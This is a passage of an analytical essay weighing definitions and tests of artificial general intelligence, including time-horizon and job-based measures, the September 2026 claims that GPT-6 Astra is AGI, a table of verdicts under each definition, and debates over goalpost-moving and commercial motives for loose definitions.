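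A system can have a long time horizon without being general. A simple program would have an enormous horizon on a test made up of sums that take people weeks. METR's tasks are far more varied, but they are mostly about software, so a horizon of 27 hours on them does not imply the same horizon in nursing or event planning.

The figure doesn't carry over fully even to real work in software and AI research. With β at 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 87% of three-hour tasks, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks at the company that take two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the horizons at 80% success estimated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.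 Naam extrapolates the estimates from a general index of ability, so the exact ratios are unreliable, and some of the tasks that employees set may be impossible for anyone. These problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, however.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar gap, with agents doing substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as borderline acceptable at this task, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below the standard.

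### Defining AGI by jobs

An economic definition has the great advantage of not requiring a definition of intelligence. If a machine does the accounts correctly, neither an employer nor a government worried about unemployment needs to care whether it understands them. Unlike the imitation game, an economic test also doesn't reward a machine for hiding its strengths.

The definition still depends on humans, both for the choice of tasks and for the comparison. Jobs exist because of human wants and limits. Offices employ proofreaders because people make typing errors, and hospitals hand patients over between shifts because nurses need to sleep. The definition also excludes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

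The list of jobs also changes as machines take them over. Imagine an economy with two kinds of work, each worth $50. Machines take over the first kind and its price falls to $5, while people move into the second kind, which grows to $95. Machines now do half of all economically valuable work by the old list, but 5% by the new one. If the list keeps changing, machines may never do "most" of the economically valuable work, because work they do cheaply stops being worth much.

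Fixing the list of jobs at a certain date solves this problem, but the definition then depends on the date chosen. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and machines now do most of what those farmers did. Under an 1800 list, a fully automated farm would go a long way towards AGI, which few people would accept. A recent list is more sensible, and GDPval in effect uses one, because its occupations were chosen by wages in May 2024. Anyone who forecasts AGI in this sense should say which year's jobs they mean.

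The definition in OpenAI's charter is weakest on generality. It uses the plural "systems", so a thousand narrow programs could together satisfy it. Nilsson foresaw this problem and argued that the field should pass his employment test by building a system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, much as they teach a new employee, rather than by automating one job after another.

Evaluators could test how well a system learns a job by choosing an occupation after the developers have finished training it, giving it the same manuals and instruction that a new employee gets, and recording how long it takes to become useful. The test would be slow and expensive, and a language model's training data would already include text about most occupations, but neither GDPval nor a time horizon measures this kind of learning.

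## Whether present systems count as AGI

The two best-known claims that AGI has arrived date from September 2026, and neither used any of these tests as its standard. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived."

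### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

Brockman was less definite than the headlines. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him telling reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there". But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports him saying that AGI had instead come in bits and pieces. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in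 a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, 吴 (2026) distinguishes the claim "Astra is AGI" from the claim "we are in the AGI era". Anyone who makes the first claim should be able to give a definition of AGI and a test result. The second is a judgement about a period of history, and it is hard to say what would disprove it.

Brockman did give one reason related to generality. AI agents had mostly been able to use a program only if someone had written a connector for it, and many programs don't support connectors. A model that can use a computer as a person does can at least attempt anything people do on one. This is a real gain in the range of tasks Astra can attempt, but it doesn't show how well Astra does them. OpenAI reported 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench,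 which 吴 describes as closer to real office work.

In his post, Huang named the Nvidia processors that had trained Astra and promised 400,000 more, but did not define AGI. He and Nvidia have previously defined it as a system that gets top scores on professional certifications and standardised tests in a range of fields, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. His claim is plausible by that definition, but it was probably plausible before Astra too. Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, a claim he based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

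OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super-useful term" in the summer of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Shortly before Brockman's remarks, he called it "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. Altman and Brockman therefore seem to disagree more about whether the term matters than about how capable the models are.

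### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has a research conference and journal, published an assessment of both claims. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Its researchers therefore collected tests that others had proposed and looked for Astra's results on each. They began with a 2020 survey that covers the imitation game, the coffee test, the robot student and the employment test, as well as less familiar ideas such as the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers can't explain from its design. They then added newer benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3. They found evidence for Astra on several dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested it on others.

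The Society also insisted on separating what one system can do from what several can do. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a different OpenAI model, so it is not evidence of what Astra can find by itself. If a company credits its newest model with what its other models have done, the newest model will look more general than it is, just as a thousand narrow programs look general when someone adds up their scores.

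The Society's own table needs the same caution, because it has no results for Astra on the imitation game or the Lovelace Test and lists "Prior GPT evidence" instead. GPT-4.5 passed the imitation game only with a carefully written persona, so it would take a new experiment to show that Astra can pass too, even though newer models can usually do what older ones could.

### The verdict under each definition

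The table below applies the current definitions and tests of AGI to the best systems of December 2026. It includes the standard that the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin and two other co-authors defended in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026). They concluded that AI does already have it.

| Definition or test | What it requires | Verdict on present systems |
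|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | doing the work of a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation | probably no; untested as a whole |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | a very wide range of tasks, with many flaws allowed | yes, since 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | breadth, with expert performance in several fields | yes |
| Google DeepMind's grid, "Emerging" | the level of an unskilled person on most cognitive tasks | yes, since 2023 |
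| Google DeepMind's grid, "Competent" | the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | no in 2023; untested since |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top grade | the full range of human cognitive tasks | no in 2025; no later rating |
| Transfer criterion | learning unfamiliar kinds of task from little experience | yes in simple video games; mostly untested elsewhere |
| Weighted scores (Dhar, Majumdar) | a chosen score on a stated set of tasks | none until someone states the tasks, weights and pass mark |
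| Hernández-Orallo's generality | solving everything up to some level of difficulty | untested on a broad set; depends on how one ranks the tasks |
| Goldfeder's adaptable intelligence | adapting to exceed people at anything they can do | no |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | reward across all computable environments | none; it has no pass mark and nobody can calculate it |
| Wang's adaptation | adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources | a matter of degree; no pass mark |
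| Bennett's artificial scientist | conducting research with limited data and money | no, judging by agents' rejected papers |
| ARC Prize | acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently | not shown; untested for most skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | full marks in ten domains of ability | no for GPT-5 (57%); no complete score for 2026 models |
| Google DeepMind's profile | beating the median adult on ten faculties | untested |
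| Imitation game | passing for human in conversation | yes for five minutes; two-hour version untested |
| Coffee test | making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | untested in full |
| Robot student | earning a degree alongside other students | untested in full |
| Marcus and Brundage's bet | eight of ten difficult tasks | no |
| Nilsson's employment test | doing the jobs people ordinarily do for pay | probably no; tests cover only parts of jobs |
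| OpenAI's charter | outperforming people at most economically valuable work | not shown; tests cover only parts of jobs |
| Reported OpenAI–Microsoft threshold | about $100 billion in profits | none; the companies dropped the clause |
| Nvidia's exam definition | top scores on professional exams in many fields | probably yes; no full set of exams |

The definitions under which present systems clearly count as AGI either require breadth at a moderate standard or use a test that suits language models. Most of the definitions that exclude present systems require the ability to do everything people can do, or to do whole jobs. The disagreement about whether Astra is AGI is therefore largely about which of these standards should define the term.

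### The case for yes

The simplest argument that present systems count as AGI predates Astra. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but it could follow instructions in order, repeat them, and choose between them depending on a condition. This made it general-purpose, unlike earlier calculating machines. Later computers were faster and had more memory, but the important step had already happened. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that ChatGPT and its rivals invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but they expected later models to be better, as later computers were better than ENIAC.

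The comparison with ENIAC is partly right. A slow computer still gets the right answer if someone waits long enough, so ENIAC's slowness did little to limit the range of problems it could solve in principle, but a language model's mistakes reduce the range of tasks it can do to a useful standard.

Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "We got AGI when we started to have language". Language models learn only to predict the next word, but he argues that this task is special because doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do an open-ended range of other things. Human reasoning is less tied to language, since someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess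 and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender draw the opposite conclusion from the same training. Their *The Myth of AGI* (2025) describes predicting words as the one thing a chatbot is proficient at, and objects to treating this as a sign that it can do important social and economic work. But the training task doesn't settle how general the resulting model is. Evolution selected people only for survival and reproduction, yet they can do many other things. The only way to find out what else the model can do is to test it on other tasks, which is a reason to give results more weight than either description.

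Chen and colleagues rely on results. They start from the assumption that people have general intelligence, so any reasonable standard has to admit ordinary people. It can't demand perfection or superintelligence, and many features of human thinking turn out to be inessential. They then look for the kind of evidence that people use to judge one another, in three tiers that Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises:

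1. **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues judged that leading language models had already reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third for general intelligence. They concluded that artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence that AI has reached the third tier, at least in mathematics. If Chen and colleagues are right, Astra was not the first AGI, because the models of February 2026 already qualified.

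Their assumption about people is hard to dispute, and it rules out several of the stricter definitions in the table. But *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply by a philosopher, objects that they shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". An ordinary person has general intelligence but can't outperform accountants, surgeons and software developers at their own jobs. A machine could therefore meet the standard of Chen and colleagues and still fall far short of the one in OpenAI's charter.

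### The case for no

Gary Marcus rejected the claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), a reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, and rejected it again in 2026. He replied to Huang within hours that there were "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He was milder about the model itself. A forum thread by gleem, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes his first reaction, that Astra looked impressive and was by several reports a genuine advance. Marcus also felt vindicated, because Astra sometimes builds explicit symbolic models of a situation, which he had long said AI would need. His position is closer to saying that Astra has not been shown to be AGI than to saying that it is not AGI.

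Ben Goertzel, who helped name AGI, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is an odd argument against human-level AI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be about as general as a very capable person. The second is more serious and fits the poor results of AI agents at open-ended research, though many people would also fail a test that required original research.

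Musser also lists weaknesses in how current models learn, and GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is one sign of them. Brockman thinks it matters little whether a system keeps its memories in its parameters or in written notes, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. He told Stratechery that writing things down had worked far better than anyone would have expected two years earlier. He is right that the storage method shouldn't matter in itself, but whether notes are good enough depends on how well models manage jobs that last for weeks.

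Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much data and computing power current models use. In his view, a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. This is far too strict as a requirement for AGI, because people would not meet it. It is reasonable to require that a machine learn about as efficiently as people do, but Astra meets that requirement only if one counts its moves in a game and ignores the text it was trained on beforehand.

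Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His test is close to Chollet's 2024 criterion. Walsh is probably right, but one such task would matter much less than a large and important group of them.

The most direct objection to Chen and colleagues is that their tiers don't measure any one property. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) gives two arguments. The first is that if each test in a series measures something different, and some don't measure what people think they do, then passing them all does not show general intelligence. The paper's example is ARC-AGI-2, on which systems that had mastered the first version scored only a few per cent. This example is now out of date, because the best competition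 entry has passed 90%.

Their second argument is better. People distinguish what someone knows from their capacity to learn, so they don't consider an adult unintelligent for failing to answer questions about an unfamiliar subject. A benchmark score reflects both, and outsiders can't separate them because companies don't publish the training data.

This objection weakens the evidence for the expert tier, especially where the questions resemble ones in textbooks. The objection is much weaker against the newest results, because a model can't have read the rules of a hidden game or the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. Subasioglu and Subasioglu would still not be satisfied, because they want a definition based on how a system works inside, including whether it combines several senses and can revise what it knows without retraining. They acknowledge that this definition is a stipulation.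 It sets a research goal, but it would also rule out a machine that did everything people can do by some other method.

### Moving the goalposts

People who think present systems count as AGI often accuse those who disagree of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as evidence of intelligence, so AI researchers are left with only the problems they haven't solved. This is usually called the AI effect, and a well-known summary is that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Chen and colleagues make a similar charge in the *Nature* article excerpted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), writing that hypotheses which "retreat before each new success" are not compelling theories but "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

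Sometimes people stop thinking a task requires intelligence only because a machine can now do it. Recognising speech was once a central problem in AI, and now most people regard it as an ordinary feature of a phone. The task hasn't become any simpler, so anyone who once said it required intelligence needs a reason to deny it now.

In other cases, a machine's success shows that the task was a bad proxy for general intelligence. Playing chess well is a fair sign of wider ability in a person, but Deep Blue's success showed that it is not in a machine. Researchers who then stopped using chess as a test of general intelligence were correcting a mistake.

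A good way to tell these apart is to ask what the machine still can't do. If nearly everyone who passes a test can also do something important that the machine can't, the test was a poor proxy for general intelligence in machines. The critic's case is stronger if they warned in advance that passing wouldn't be enough, as ARC Prize did when it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The case is much weaker if the critic can't name anything the machine lacks, or proposes a new standard that most people would fail.

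The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He helped develop the definition based on ten domains of ability, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, some of which Forrester says look more like superintelligence. The dates don't support the charge, because Marcus made the bet at the end of 2024, before the ability-based definition came out and long before Astra. But Forrester is right that some of the ten tasks require far more than ordinary human ability.

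The standard can also move in the other direction. In their October 2023 podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Bender and Hanna described the claim in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay as "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after every advance to keep them apart, while the leading companies are now trying to remove it. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI, for example, has had three different tests: economically valuable work in its charter, a profit threshold in the reported contract, and a personal judgement at the launch of Astra. The charter's definition never changed, but nobody at the launch showed that Astra had met it.

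### Who gains from a loose definition

Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mostly serve the financial interests of the people trying to build it. A vague promise of something immensely powerful helps attract investment and public money and makes present harms seem less important. They also see its influence in policy, including the Stargate data-centre project and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

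The claims of September 2026 fit this account fairly well. Nvidia sells the processors that Huang's post advertised, and in 2025 it announced plans, not yet final, to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for a definition and an independent check of the result. People with similar interests also don't all say the same thing. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post.

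*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) turns this advice into a procedure for examining the definition before examining the machine. The first part is to score the definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public claim. The second is to audit who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. A government deciding whether to write someone else's definition into law could use the results.

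Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under Google DeepMind's levels, the ability tests or the measures of skill learning. It was undecided under the economic definitions, for lack of evidence that machines were replacing workers, and people who reject the term altogether declined to answer. Aguilera Briones concludes that these definitions measure different quantities rather than giving competing estimates of the same one.

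One person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, so it is unclear whether anyone else would get the same results, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges. The audit is probably the more useful part, because its questions have factual answers. The framework also shows how little there was to assess in September, because Huang and Brockman gave no definition for an evaluator to start from. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she did not believe Astra was AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to withhold a verdict, but not to conclude that Astra isn't AGI.

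The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that the vagueness of "AGI" matters more as AI gets closer to it. In 2000, existing systems would have had the same status under nearly every definition in the table that has a threshold, so people could discuss AGI usefully without choosing a definition. By 2026, the status of existing systems depended on the definition. A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would have applied since 2023 under one definition and might not apply for years under another.

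### Whether to stop using the term

If the term "AGI" now causes more confusion than it prevents, one response is to stop using it. Altman's remarks suggest this, and he says that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also avoids the term and prefers "powerful AI". According to 吴, Amodei uses this to mean a system that matches or exceeds top experts in most important fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. This definition also has gaps, but it gives a much better idea than "AGI" of what to look for.

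Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, distrusts the companies' motives for dropping the term AGI. He told Fortune, as quoted in the newsletter enlightenedspectator, that calling the term useless was "a way for the company to steer clear of regulation" while it kept building more powerful models. For years OpenAI had told the public that it was building AGI and that this could be dangerous. If it stops using the term just as its models come close to meeting some of the definitions, critics can no longer hold it to that promise.

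Tegmark's worry is reasonable, but whether it applies depends on what replaces the term "AGI". A company that named specific abilities, the tests for them and the safeguards it would adopt at each score would be easier to hold to account than one that promised to be careful with AGI. "Superintelligence" is no better defined than "AGI", and because it implies a higher threshold, a company could put off any duties attached to it for longer.
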